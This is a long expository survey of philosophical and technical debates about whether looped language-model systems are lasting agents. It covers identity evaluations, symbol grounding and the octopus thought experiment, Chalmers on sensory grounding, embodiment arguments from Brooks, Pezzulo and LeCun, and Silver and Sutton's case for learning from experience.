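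### Whether there is one lasting agent

An agent that pursues a goal for a month has to remain the same agent, or nearly the same, throughout. Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that systems built on language models do not reliably do this and that people should stop treating them as normal agents. They attribute this problem to four properties of the model, which they call pathologies.

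| Pathology | What it means | What a harness can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Statelessness | The model keeps no record of one call when the next begins | Store notes and transcripts, which the model must read as new input |
| Stochasticity | The same prompt can lead to different outputs, because the software samples from probabilities | Reduce the randomness, with mixed results |
| Semantic sensitivity | A small change in wording can greatly change the output | Require fixed formats, which make tool use more predictable but leave the model open to misleading text |
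| Linguistic intermediation | The model receives descriptions of its surroundings in tokens, and some information may be lost | Supply results from tools, which still arrive as tokens |

Perrier and Bennett accept that people and companies change too. But a person remains the same person however anyone describes them, and stable legal practices keep a company the same company. The identity of a looped model depends much more on how it is described. Two agents can also share one model and parts of one memory, which makes it hard to say where one ends and the other begins. Perrier and Bennett suspect that any fix would have a drawback, because the flexibility that makes models unstable also makes them useful.

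They call for two kinds of test. Researchers would look inside models for structures that correspond to agency, and would measure from outside how well a system keeps its identity. Their follow-up, *Agent Identity Evals*, defines five scores for the outside tests:

- Identifiability is the share of fresh starts from the same prompt in which the agent describes itself in matching terms.
- Continuity is the share of questions it answers correctly from earlier information. A tester might assign it the number 2934 at the first step and ask for it at the fourth.
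- Consistency compares its answers to differently worded versions of a question. Five versions give ten pairs of answers, so one odd answer among five leaves six matching pairs and a score of 0.6.
- Persistence measures how little its account of itself and its goals changes from one session to the next.
- Recovery measures how far corrections bring it back after a misleading prompt. If the prompt moves its description 0.4 away from the original and corrections reduce this to 0.1, the score is 1 − 0.1/0.4, or 0.75.

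The persistence score is flawed because it divides each change between neighbouring sessions by the largest difference between any two sessions. An agent that moved steadily towards a completely different goal in ten equal steps would score about 0.9, while one that alternated between two almost identical descriptions would score close to 0. Comparing each session directly with the first would detect the drift. In a separate measurement of this kind, the agents' descriptions moved away from the original over repeated interactions.

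Later studies suggest that stored text alone doesn't guarantee a stable identity. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) found that an agent's conversation could appear to recover from a disturbance when the agent had not returned to its assigned identity, even though the description of that identity was still in its context. *The Situated Identity Test* (2026) distinguishes remembering recorded facts from having a history of one's own. An agent that looks up every fact correctly and stays in character may still claim to remember an event that isn't in its recorded history.

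The philosopher Jonathan Birch goes further and calls the lasting partner in a conversation an illusion, because only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next. Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin reply in *Where is the Mind?* that the network also carries information forward internally. When Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token, it can draw on the previous 100 through 8 channels in each of 80 layers. That makes 64,000 links, each carrying 128 numbers. But the same weights would compute these numbers again from the same text, so they add less than they appear to. They also provide no connection when a harness starts a new prompt from a short note.

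Perrier and Bennett's argument is strongest against the assumption that an agent is dependable because it has a name and a memory file. It is weaker against the claim that such a system is an agent, since the four pathologies come in degrees and agency may too. A person with severe amnesia who relies on a notebook is unreliable and easy to mislead, but still acts on goals.

### The comparison with the brain's language areas

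The objection that the loop is only part of an agent does not depend on any of this. It came up in an online debate in early 2023 about how much computing power human-level AI would need. One participant argued for comparing GPT-3 with the brain's language areas rather than the whole brain. Making GPT-3 larger would then be like enlarging only those areas, which would not produce a general intelligence.

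The figures in the debate were rough estimates even then. One estimate was about 10¹³ operations per second for the whole brain and a tenth of that for the language areas, so the language areas would perform 300 billion operations in 0.3 seconds. A brain estimate ten times higher would give 3 trillion. Two passes through GPT-3 took about 800 billion, between those two figures. Learning was estimated to take the language areas 10²¹ to 10²² operations over roughly 30 years, against 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3, which also needed hundreds of times more text. The participant cited studies in which language models' internal activity predicted recordings from people's brains as they processed language.

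Another participant replied that such matches are weak evidence. If the brain's visual system worked like one type of neural network and scientists knew only a different type, they would still find many similarities between the two. Equal numbers of operations are even weaker evidence, since two machines can do the same amount of arithmetic for different purposes.

Better support comes from research on people. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues distinguish knowing a language's rules and patterns from using language to get things done. Some people with severe damage to the brain's language areas can barely produce or understand a sentence, but can still do arithmetic, play chess and work out what another person believes. In brain scans of healthy people, these areas respond strongly to sentences and only weakly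 to sums or logic problems. Mahowald and colleagues concluded that models had largely mastered the rules and patterns but were uneven at reasoning, social understanding and keeping track of a situation, so fluent text is poor evidence of these other abilities.

This doesn't show that a language model can do only what the language areas do. A network trained on text, code and mathematics may divide the same work differently from the brain. Mahowald and colleagues allow that separate abilities could develop inside one network, or that engineers could connect a model to other modules. Training on task success has since targeted several of the abilities they found weak. The comparison with the language areas was more plausible for GPT-3 than for a model trained to find and fix bugs in a large program.

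Defenders of looped models also reply that a harness can turn a component into a whole agent by adding memory, tools and a way to carry out plans. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) describes how goals, beliefs and a self-model can be stored in the weights, the context window or an external memory. Replacing the model leaves most of this content in place but can change how the system uses it. Defenders who reply this way accept the objection about the bare model and attribute agency to the whole system, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini did from the start.

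The reply succeeds only if the added parts supply what was missing. A calculator does this for arithmetic. A memory file is a more doubtful substitute for human memory, because a system can read a note about a mistake without having become better at the task. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning from reward, adds that a system also needs goals it can learn to achieve through its own experience.

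## Whether understanding requires senses

In arguing that Klaus has beliefs, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assume that the sentences in his memory are about something. People who read a Smallville sentence about a stove have seen stoves and felt their heat, but the text-only model behind Klaus had only processed the word. If "stove" means nothing to the system itself, Klaus has no beliefs about stoves, however well the program organises his sentences.

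Philosophers argued about whether understanding requires senses long before computers existed. Thomas Aquinas held that nothing is in the human intellect that was not first in the senses, and Descartes held that the intellect can think without the senses. The modern dispute began with a puzzle about whether someone could learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese.

### A dictionary that leads only to more words

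In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer, and not just to the people who read them. This is the symbol grounding problem. Grounding is the connection between a word and what it stands for, such as between "apple" and apples. Harnad imagined a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Each entry explains one string of unfamiliar shapes with other such strings. The learner can look those up too, but finds only more shapes and eventually comes back to the first.

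An English dictionary might define a foal as a young horse, and a horse as the animal that a foal grows into. These definitions are circular, but someone who can already recognise horses can understand them, and can also learn what a zebra is from the words "a horse with stripes" without seeing one. Harnad calls learning from the things themselves direct grounding, and learning from definitions indirect grounding. He and his colleagues analysed dictionaries to find the smallest set of words from which a reader could learn all the rest by definition. About 1,000 words can be enough. The reader must learn those words some other way, because grounding cannot be "indirect all the way down", as Harnad writes in *Vector Grounding* (2023).

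Harnad argues that words get their meaning through trial and error with the body. A child learns to pick ripe berries and leave the unripe ones because mistakes taste bad. Seeing and naming berries would not be enough, because the child has to learn how to act on each kind of thing.

One objection is that language models learn from other people's experience, just as blind people learn about colour from the sighted. Harnad replies that blind people understand these explanations because they have grounded many other words through touch, hearing and movement, whereas a text-only model has grounded none.

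In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (December 2025), Harnad also concludes that a model can give verbal grounding to a grounded learner without being grounded itself, because the words of a definition have to mean something only to the learner. If someone who knows horses and stripes asks a chatbot what a zebra is, the answer works as well as a zoologist's. A model's success as a teacher is therefore no evidence that it understands what it teaches. Harnad accepts that language models pass the verbal Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person, but he calls this cheating because the models draw on an enormous store of text by people whose words are grounded. He would be persuaded by a robot that could also recognise and handle the things it talked about as well as a person can, over a lifetime.

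Harnad's dictionary example shows that no one can begin to learn what words mean from definitions alone, but it leaves open whether something other than senses and muscles could provide the start. A model trained on computer tasks has to tell files from folders and use the right command for each, and it gets an error when it chooses wrongly. The error is text, but it depends on the state of the disk, not on another definition. Harnad would not accept this as a source of meaning, because he requires a continuous physical connection to things in the world. Still, his objection that definitions are circular is much weaker for the word "file" than for the word "apple".

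### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) apply Harnad's problem to language models through a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. In time it learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. It also notices that some words occur in similar contexts and can often replace one another. But if someone put a coconut and a rope in front of it, it would not know which was called "coconut" and which was called "rope".

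One day O feels lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, since A mostly wants company and expects only coherent replies. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. O has often seen B reply "Cool idea, great job!" to messages about ropes and nails, so it sends that. This may well satisfy A, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. O has nothing useful to send, and A would discover the deception if she survived long enough.

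Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between an expression and a communicative intent, which is what the speaker wants to convey about something outside language. Understanding means recovering that intent from the expression. A system trained only to predict text receives only the expressions, so they conclude that more text can't help it understand. They also gave a version of the bear emergency to GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

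The story leads to two separate conclusions, that O has not learned what the words mean and that O will eventually give itself away. The second is now less convincing because, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, language models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. They retell the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch. O's messages may still seem meaningless to a reader, but this version includes no failure by O to support that intuition.

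Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems trained only to predict text, so they can reply that it never covered today's models. They accepted that a system might learn some aspects of meaning from tasks with labeled answers, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They also conceded that computer code on the web includes tests that pair inputs with correct outputs, which would give partial grounding to a learner equipped to use them. Since developers now train most models on tasks as well, a good answer about catapults does not refute the claim about text alone. But the same limit makes the octopus thought experiment weak evidence about the models people use.

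### Chalmers's thinker without senses

*Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding* (Chalmers 2023) examines the argument from grounding, which concludes that language models lack genuine thought because they lack senses and genuine thought requires senses. Chalmers mainly attacks the premise that thought requires senses, which he calls the sense-thought thesis. The thesis holds that anything that thinks at some time must have been able to sense at that time or earlier, so it allows that a person who had lost every sense could still think. The version at issue covers all possible thinkers, not only humans. Aquinas accepted the thesis for humans but rejected it in general, because he believed that angels think without senses.

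Chalmers counts a system as sensing if it has input from outside, sensory experience, or picture-like representations. This broad definition helps his opponents, because it makes it harder to find a thinker that doesn't sense.

A single possible case of understanding without senses would refute the thesis. In the 11th century the philosopher Avicenna imagined a man created in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that he felt nothing. Avicenna thought the man would still affirm his own existence. The floating man has senses that he isn't using, so Chalmers goes further and describes a "pure thinker", which can think but has never had senses or even mental images. It might be an AI system with no inputs or outputs that judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many primes. Such a system seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that whatever seems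 conceivable is possible unless we have reason to conclude otherwise.

The most serious defeater would be a hidden essence of thinking, in the way that water turned out to be H₂O. If every case of thinking turned out to consist of a process that needs senses, the imagined system would only be doing something similar, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He replies that schminking would be on a par with thinking in most ways that matter. He also finds no convincing candidate for the essence among five current theories:

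- Concept empiricism holds that concepts consist partly of sensory experience or representations. This is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two".
- Externalism holds that what a thought is about depends on the thinker's surroundings. Thinking about water may require some connection to water, but thinking that two plus two is four does not seem to need one.
- The extended mind thesis, which Chalmers developed with Andy Clark, holds that tools such as notebooks can be part of a person's thinking. Their argument compares such tools with processes inside the head, so it assumes that some thinking happens without tools.
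- Embodied and enactive theories, the last two, hold that the body or its movements are part of thinking. Arithmetic may require mental acts, but it is hard to see why it would require the ability to move.

Chalmers accepts that each theory may be true of some thinking, but a theory would rule out a pure thinker only if it were true of all thinking.

A language model differs from a pure thinker because it receives and produces text. Chalmers suggests that its nearest parallel is a "pure thinker/talker", which understands and uses language but has no other sense. Having language makes a large difference to what such a being could think about.

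| Subject | Pure thinker | Thinker/talker |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, logic, its own existence | Yes | Yes |
| Causes and laws in the outside world | It can form hypotheses about their structure | It can also learn about them from what people say |
| Particular people and substances, such as Barack Obama or water | Only through descriptions | Yes, through testimony |
| Redness, loudness, pain | Partly at best | Partly, though it can use the words knowledgeably |
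| Walking, dancing, riding a bicycle | Partly | Partly |
| Space | Its mathematical structure, but perhaps not space as people perceive it | Much the same |

A thinker/talker can start to think about Obama through testimony, such as sentences about his presidency and his birth in Hawaii, because the name reaches it through a chain of speakers that leads back to him. Most people who can think about Obama have never met him either. Chalmers compares the thinker/talker's grasp of redness to that of Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary can hold a conversation about red, but there is something about it she has yet to grasp.

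The argument is weakest at the start, where Chalmers describes a system that really judges and proves. Harnad regards computation as the manipulation of symbols by their shape, which requires no understanding of them. He could say that the imagined system proves theorems the way a calculator adds, without thinking about numbers. Chalmers can answer that he has shown only what is possible. He does not argue that language models think, and he sets aside other objections, such as that they lack consciousness. In his slides for a public debate, *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding* (2023), Chalmers distinguishes behaving as if one understands from experiencing as if one does. He suggests that current models may do the first and not the second, and that any further question about whether they "really" understand becomes, at some point, a question about words.

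### A prediction about text tasks

Chalmers also asks whether senses improve thinking even if it doesn't require them. Suppose developers train one model on text and photographs, and another on text that includes all the data from the same photographs. If both models are powerful enough and similar in design and size, he expects them to do about equally well on text tasks, because converting between images and text would be nearly trivial for them. The text-only and multimodal versions of GPT-4 did similarly on standardised exams, but this was only suggestive, because nobody had given them equivalent information. Later experiments have tested the question more directly.

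The prediction is weaker than it sounds. If a multimodal model did better, a defender could say that the text-only model was not yet powerful enough. Images could also help a great deal in practice without contradicting Chalmers, because people almost never write down everything in a photograph. He claims that the benefit would come from the extra information, not from having a sense. Sensory input would still influence the text-only model, because its text would record what cameras had captured.

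If a model processes an image and a written list of the image's colour values in much the same way, it would be odd if only the image gave it a sensory concept of red. Perhaps neither gives it one. Chalmers leaves the question open but leans towards the view that a text-only model processing such a list might be sensing in some way.

### Vectors and what they refer to

Unlike Chalmers, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what would connect a model's internal states to the world. A language model computes with vectors, and training places the vectors of similar words close together. But this relates words only to other words, so Harnad's problem applies to vectors too. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem.

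Coelho Mollo and Millière find five ideas called grounding in the literature. Referential grounding connects the representation of "dog" to dogs. Sensorimotor grounding connects it to other representations in the same system, such as a mental image of a dog. Relational grounding connects it to words like "pet" and "furry". In communicative grounding, two speakers make sure they are using "dog" in the same way. Epistemic grounding connects the word to a store of facts about dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the grounding problem, because the others connect representations to further representations, whose meaning also needs explaining.

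They classify Harnad's own solution as sensorimotor and reject it on these grounds. This is not quite fair to Harnad, who requires the ability to recognise and handle real dogs, not just a mental picture of one. They and Harnad agree that words need a connection to things but disagree about which connections are enough.

Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on philosophical theories of representation to set two conditions for an internal state to represent something. First, the state must carry information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire. Second, evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information. This history gives the state a function, just as the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping kept past animals alive. Having a function also makes error possible. Some brain cells have the function of detecting edges, so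 when an optical illusion activates them where there is no edge, their response is an error.

Language models meet the first condition indirectly, because the people who wrote their training text had perceived and handled things. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this to the way most people can talk about enriched uranium without having been near any. The comparison is imperfect because those people have direct contact with many other things. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière call the model's complete dependence on others a substantial difference from the biological case.

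For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the training that follows text prediction. Suppose human judges compare two answers about uranium and prefer the more accurate one. Training then strengthens the internal states that help the model produce accurate answers, and whether an answer is accurate depends on facts about uranium. The model can still make mistakes, because a state can have a function and sometimes fail at it. They argue more cautiously that text prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains. A model that predicts moves in a board game, for example, does better if it keeps track of the position.

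The main argument has a gap, because judges reward what they believe to be accurate. If they share a false belief about uranium, training will strengthen the false answer. Training a model to write programs that pass tests avoids some of this problem, since the result depends on what the program does when it runs rather than on anyone's opinion.

Others find the account too permissive. In a comment on the blog post, Wojciech Kryszak asks how a language model differs from an ordinary industrial controller, since engineers also choose the controller's internal states because they guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept much of this comparison, because they allow that very simple systems have meaningful states and do not claim that language models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what the model has then gained from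 referential grounding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but denies that Coelho Mollo and Millière have solved the problem.

One of their thought experiments involves two models with identical weights. Developers trained the first, and the second got its weights from random numbers by coincidence. Given the same prompt, both models produce the same probabilities for every token. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only the first model's words refer to anything, because only the first has a history of selection. Grounding in their sense therefore can't explain why one system succeeds at a task and another fails.

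Coelho Mollo and Millière's account also implies that extra senses and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding, meaning that a model's states refer to things in the world. CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021, was trained only to match photographs with captions, so they doubt that its states refer to the things in the photographs. Using a language model with fixed weights in a robot adds nothing to the model's grounding. RT-2 is a better candidate because its training adjusted the weights to produce movements that achieve goals in the physical world. For looped systems, Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether the meaning belongs to the model, to the whole program around it or to the loop as it runs over time.

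### Borrowing from people who have senses

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé argued in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (December 2025) that language models circumvent the grounding problem rather than solve it. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that represents connections between things as arrows, to compare two routes from a question to an answer. A person can consult reliable texts and interpret them, or prompt a trained model and interpret its output. In their analysis, the person also has an arrow to the world, which represents direct experience. The model has no such arrow, and its apparent grasp of meaning comes from people who had that experience.

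They count the model's answer as sound when:

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Here h is the person's situation, including what they know and want to find out. P_AI(h) is the set of statements the person gets from the model's answer, and P_human(h) is the set an ideally informed person could get from the texts. The symbol ⊆ means that the second set contains everything in the first. Suppose the texts support only two statements about a museum, that it opens at ten and that it closes on Mondays. If the model answers that it opens at ten, the answer is sound. If the model adds that the museum has a café, that is a hallucination, even if there is a café. If the texts give an outdated opening time and the model repeats it, the answer is wrong but not a hallucination. Floridi and colleagues consider hallucination part of how these systems work, not a fault that engineers could remove completely.

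Harnad agrees that the models lack grounding, but he thinks they are cheating and that "circumvent" is too mild a word for it. He also thinks the arrow of experience leaves out too much, because grounding requires acting in the world as well as receiving information from it. Coelho Mollo and Millière would instead object that needing people in order to acquire meaning is different from needing people to read meaning into the output. Children also learn most words from others, and nobody concludes that their words mean something only to the listener.

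The two routes describe a trained model answering a single question, so they don't fit a looped model well. When a looped model requests the latest reading from a thermometer, the number it receives does not come from anything a person wrote. The model still interprets the number using what it learned from human text, but its information about today's temperature does not come from anyone's experience.

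### No meaning, partial meaning and failure

People who say that a language model lacks grounding may mean that its words have no meaning for it, that it only partly understands some things, or that it will fail at certain tasks. These claims are independent, and writers combine them in different ways.

| | Are its words meaningless to the model? | Does it grasp some things only partly? | Will it fail at text tasks as a result? |
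|---|---|---|---|
| Harnad | Yes, unless it is also a robot that can handle what the words refer to | No, it lacks even the first 1,000 words | No, it can pass as a person in conversation by cheating |
| Bender and Koller | Yes, if its only training is text prediction | It learns an incomplete reflection of meaning | Yes, eventually |
| Chalmers | Not for lack of senses | Yes, if it thinks at all | No, given equal information and enough power |
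| Coelho Mollo and Millière | No, at least for some of its states and outputs | They do not address this | They treat the quality of its output as a separate question |
| Floridi and colleagues | Yes, the meaning comes from people | No, they advise against attributing any understanding to it | Sometimes, through hallucination |

A model's performance on text tasks is direct evidence only about the last column. No exam result could refute Harnad's argument, but the argument also gives no reason to expect a looped model to fail at finding concert tickets. Partial understanding is harder to test. Researchers can check whether a model trained on text relates colours to one another as people do, but a good match would show only that it had learned the structure of colour, which Chalmers already allows, and not that it knew what red looks like.

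## The view that an agent needs a body and its own experience

Apart from the dispute about meaning, critics say that a looped model lacks something else an agent needs, such as a body, learning from the results of its own actions, or something to lose. Animals have all three, so people often treat them as a single requirement, but a machine can have one without the others. A robot run by a vision-language-action model has a body but usually learns nothing lasting while it works. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program from 2017, had no body but learned chess by playing millions of games against itself. Neither had anything to lose by failing.

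### Moving before speaking

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the classic case for a body in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), which based his approach to AI on two principles. Situatedness means a system responds to the world as it is at that moment, rather than to a description someone has prepared. Embodiment means it has a body, so its movements immediately change what it senses. In another 1991 article, Brooks described an airline reservation system as situated but not embodied, because it responds to a constantly changing stream of requests but only by receiving and sending messages. The same is true of a text-only model running in a loop.

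Brooks thought that working with robots forced researchers to deal with difficulties such as shadows or a slipping wheel, which they could leave out when they wrote a program's inputs by hand. He also argued from evolution, which took billions of years to produce animals that could see and move about, and very little time after that to produce language and mathematics. He concluded that reasoning would be fairly simple once seeing and moving were in place. Engineers have since built systems that are good at writing and calculating before they had robots with reliable hands. Brooks was right that seeing and moving are harder than reasoning, but a machine evidently doesn't have to master movement before it can write and calculate.

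Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, use evidence from neuroscience to argue that movement comes first. They define a world model as a representation of the hidden state of the surroundings, together with a way to predict how actions will change it. Children build such a model first and attach words to it later, so a child has usually dropped and broken things before learning the word "fragile". Developers of vision-language-action models often work in the reverse order, starting with a trained language model and then adding vision and movement.

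Pezzulo and colleagues describe five kinds of brain circuit that current robots mostly lack. Their fullest example is navigation. As a rat crosses a room, each of its grid cells fires at regularly spaced points, which gives the rat a kind of coordinate system. Much of this pattern exists before the rat has explored anything, and movement then aligns it with the room. The same circuits also respond to things other than places. Some of these cells fired at particular pitches when rats held down a lever until a changing tone reached a target pitch. Brain scans also showed a grid-like pattern when people judged fictional characters who differed in competence and popularity.

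The other four circuits deal with more immediate needs:

- One detects possible actions. Whether a monkey can pick a fruit depends on the length of its arm as well as on the position of the fruit, and the monkey can walk along a branch to bring the fruit within reach.
- One regulates exploration, by making an animal more alert and quicker to learn where there is something to find out.
- One predicts the body's needs, such as food or warmth, and prompts the animal to act before they become urgent.
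- One sends a copy of each movement command to the senses, which then cancel the sensations that the movement was bound to cause. This lets an animal tell its own effects from other events.

A harness provides a crude substitute for this last copy by labeling which parts of the transcript the model wrote and which came from a tool. It does much less to replace the others.

The evidence about grid cells shows how animals came to think about abstract things, but engineers can start elsewhere because, unlike evolution, they aren't limited to modifying what an animal already has. Pezzulo and colleagues raise this doubt themselves. They do not know which features of brains are essential and which are accidents of evolution, and they allow that passive training and active exploration might lead to similar representations of something like space. Their paper gives good reasons to try the biological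 approach but weaker reasons to think it is the only one that could work.

In The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025), the computer scientist Benjamin Spiegel argues that a general intelligence must be able to solve physical problems, such as repairing a car or untying a knot. Sweeping a floor, unlike playing the board game Othello, can't be done with pen and paper. Spiegel suspects that language models mostly learn elaborate rules about which words go together. A person rejects the sentence "the fridge is in the apple" because they know that fridges are bigger than apples. A model could reject it using a special grammatical rule for the words "fridge" and "apple", and with enough text it could learn a huge number of such rules.

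Spiegel also thinks that adding cameras is not enough. Developers often train separate networks for text, images and movement, then join them by mapping everything into one space of vectors. Early versions pushed the vectors for a picture and its caption close together, although one picture can have many captions and a robot can carry out one instruction in many ways. Newer methods are less strict, but separate parts of the network still turn the shared vectors into words, pictures or movements. Spiegel thinks this scatters the meaning of a concept among these parts and may make it inconsistent. He would prefer one perception system for everything a machine sees, including writing, and one action system for everything it does, including speech.

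Spiegel's criticism of joined networks applies better to models built from separately trained parts than to models trained on several kinds of data from the start. His claim about physical problems depends partly on his definition of general intelligence. A paralysed mechanic can't repair a car alone but may know exactly how to do it, and few people would say that the mechanic lacks general intelligence. Spiegel could answer that the mechanic understands cars from years of handling them. The requirement would then be knowledge, which leaves open how else a system could get it.

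### How much a four-year-old has seen

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that text contains too little of this knowledge. He supports this with an estimate that appears in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024). A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes per second. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, a set of notes on LeCun's argument, gives the figures behind that rate: a million nerve fibres for each of two eyes, and 10 bytes per second for each fibre. The sum is:

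16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

*Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* puts the model's training text at 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to finish it. By these figures, the child has received more than 50 times as much data as the model.

LeCun has since changed both numbers. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him as putting the optic nerve at about one million bytes per second and the text at 10¹⁴ bytes. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that he now considers the amounts of visual data and text about equal. Other estimates for the optic nerve range from 1 to 10 million bits per second, or 125,000 to 1.25 million bytes per second.

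| Estimate | Data per second from the eyes | Child's total at age four | Model's text | Child's total ÷ model's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun in 2024 | 20 million bytes | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 58 |
| LeCun's later version | 1 million bytes | 5.8 × 10¹³ bytes | 10¹⁴ bytes | 0.6 |
| Lowest estimate for the nerve | 125,000 bytes | 7.2 × 10¹² bytes | 10¹⁴ bytes | 0.07 |

The child's large lead in the first row reverses if we assume a rate 20 times lower and a text five times larger.

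Bytes are also a poor measure of what someone can learn. By the 2024 estimate, a child who stares at a wall for an hour receives 72 billion bytes and learns almost nothing. Most visual data repeats what the eyes received a moment before. LeCun replies that self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting missing parts of its data, needs this repetition. A system can predict the hidden half of a chair only because the visible half gives clues about it, and data with no repetition would look random. This is a fair reply, but it means that the amount a system can learn from a byte differs between video and text, so comparing total bytes is not very informative.

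The abilities of blind people are a more serious problem for the estimate. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox when he was about one, and in 1711 he became a professor of mathematics at Cambridge, where he lectured on optics. Children who have never seen also learn to speak, reason and find their way around. If the volume of visual data explained human understanding, they should be far behind sighted children. Their abilities suggest that the amount of data matters less than what a learner can do with it. They do not count against the need for a body, since blind children learn by touching, listening and moving.

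Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that a five-year-old has heard at most about 60 million words, while OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 500 billion tokens, some 8,000 times as many. Children must therefore have some other help in learning language. Blind children learn language without hearing more words than sighted children, so sight cannot be the only help. Inborn structure, touch, movement and the company of other people may also contribute.

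Video isn't scarce either. YouTube's users upload about 500 hours of it every minute, or 16,000 hours in roughly half an hour. LeCun's better argument is about how a system learns from video and what it can do with the result. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he explains that a model can give each possible next word a probability because the number of words is limited, but it cannot do this for every possible next frame of a film. He wants a system to learn a simplified description of the scene, without details such as the exact movement of each leaf, and to make predictions about that description.

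LeCun also wants such a system to predict the results of its own actions. He describes babies of about eight months in high chairs, who throw one toy after another on the floor and watch them fall. A helium balloon fascinates them because it doesn't fall. A film of falling toys would show the same motion, but a baby who throws them can choose which object to test next. Researchers disagree about whether watching or acting comes first. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) describes infants as watching passively, then learning what their own movements do, and only later experimenting. Others point out that babies wave their arms and move their eyes from the beginning. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) proposes a design that combines learning from observation with learning from action and switches between them.

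LeCun accepts an exception in astronomy. Astronomers can't move the planets, but they have learned to predict their paths, and he grants that their models are in some sense causal. Watching can therefore be enough when the right description of a system is simple. A learner gains most from acting when several explanations fit everything it has seen so far.

### Learning from what happens next

One can argue for learning by action without claiming that an agent needs a body. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, whose work on learning from reward won the 2024 Turing Award, argue that AI trained on human text will give way to AI that learns from its own experience. They expect these agents to operate in one long stream of events rather than in short conversations, to act through many channels besides talking to people, and to receive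 rewards based on the results of their actions.

To explain the last requirement, Silver and Sutton compare two ways of judging a cake recipe. An expert can read it and decide whether it looks good, or somebody can bake the cake and report how it tastes. They call only the taster's report a grounded reward. A system that learns from the expert can't discover a recipe that the expert wrongly dislikes. They add that a system trained to match experts from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and that it would have had to test its ideas to correct this, because further thinking in the same terms wouldn't have been enough.

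Sutton makes a sharper case to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025). He argues that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen. Like the defenders of the simulator account, he points out that predicting a text does not change it, and he concludes that the model has no goal. Without a goal, he says, nothing the model says counts as right, so nothing can correct it. If a user responds unexpectedly, the model does not change.

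Sutton's own method, temporal difference learning, shows the kind of correction he has in mind. A system estimates how well things are going, acts, and estimates again. In its simplest form, the error is:

error = r + V(after) − V(before)

V is the system's estimate of the total reward from that point on, and r is any reward it received in between. Suppose a win at chess is worth 1, and a program's estimate is 0.5. It captures a piece and the estimate rises to 0.6. The error is +0.1, and the program becomes more likely to make that move in similar positions. If the opponent's reply reveals a trap and the estimate drops to 0.2, the error is −0.4 and the program learns to avoid that sequence of moves. Errors in text prediction measure how well the model predicted what another writer wrote next, so they don't show the results of the model's own choices.

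This objection is about learning, not sight or touch. It applies to a robot with excellent cameras if the robot's weights are fixed, but not to a text-only model that learns lastingly from the results of its commands. Silver and Sutton's examples of grounded rewards include exam results, profits and carbon dioxide levels, all of which a system can receive as text. They also count running code and operating a telescope remotely as ways to act in the world.

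Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, answers much of the objection. A model rewarded for programs that pass their tests has a goal in Sutton's sense, and the tests define what counts as right. Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more, with a proof checker verifying its steps. In the interview with Patel, Sutton accepts that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he considers mathematics a special case because a system can compute the consequences of its assumptions, whereas it has to observe the consequences of acting in the physical world. Programming falls in between, because a program's behavior on a particular computer follows from rules, but there are so many rules that programmers usually have to run the program to find out what it does.

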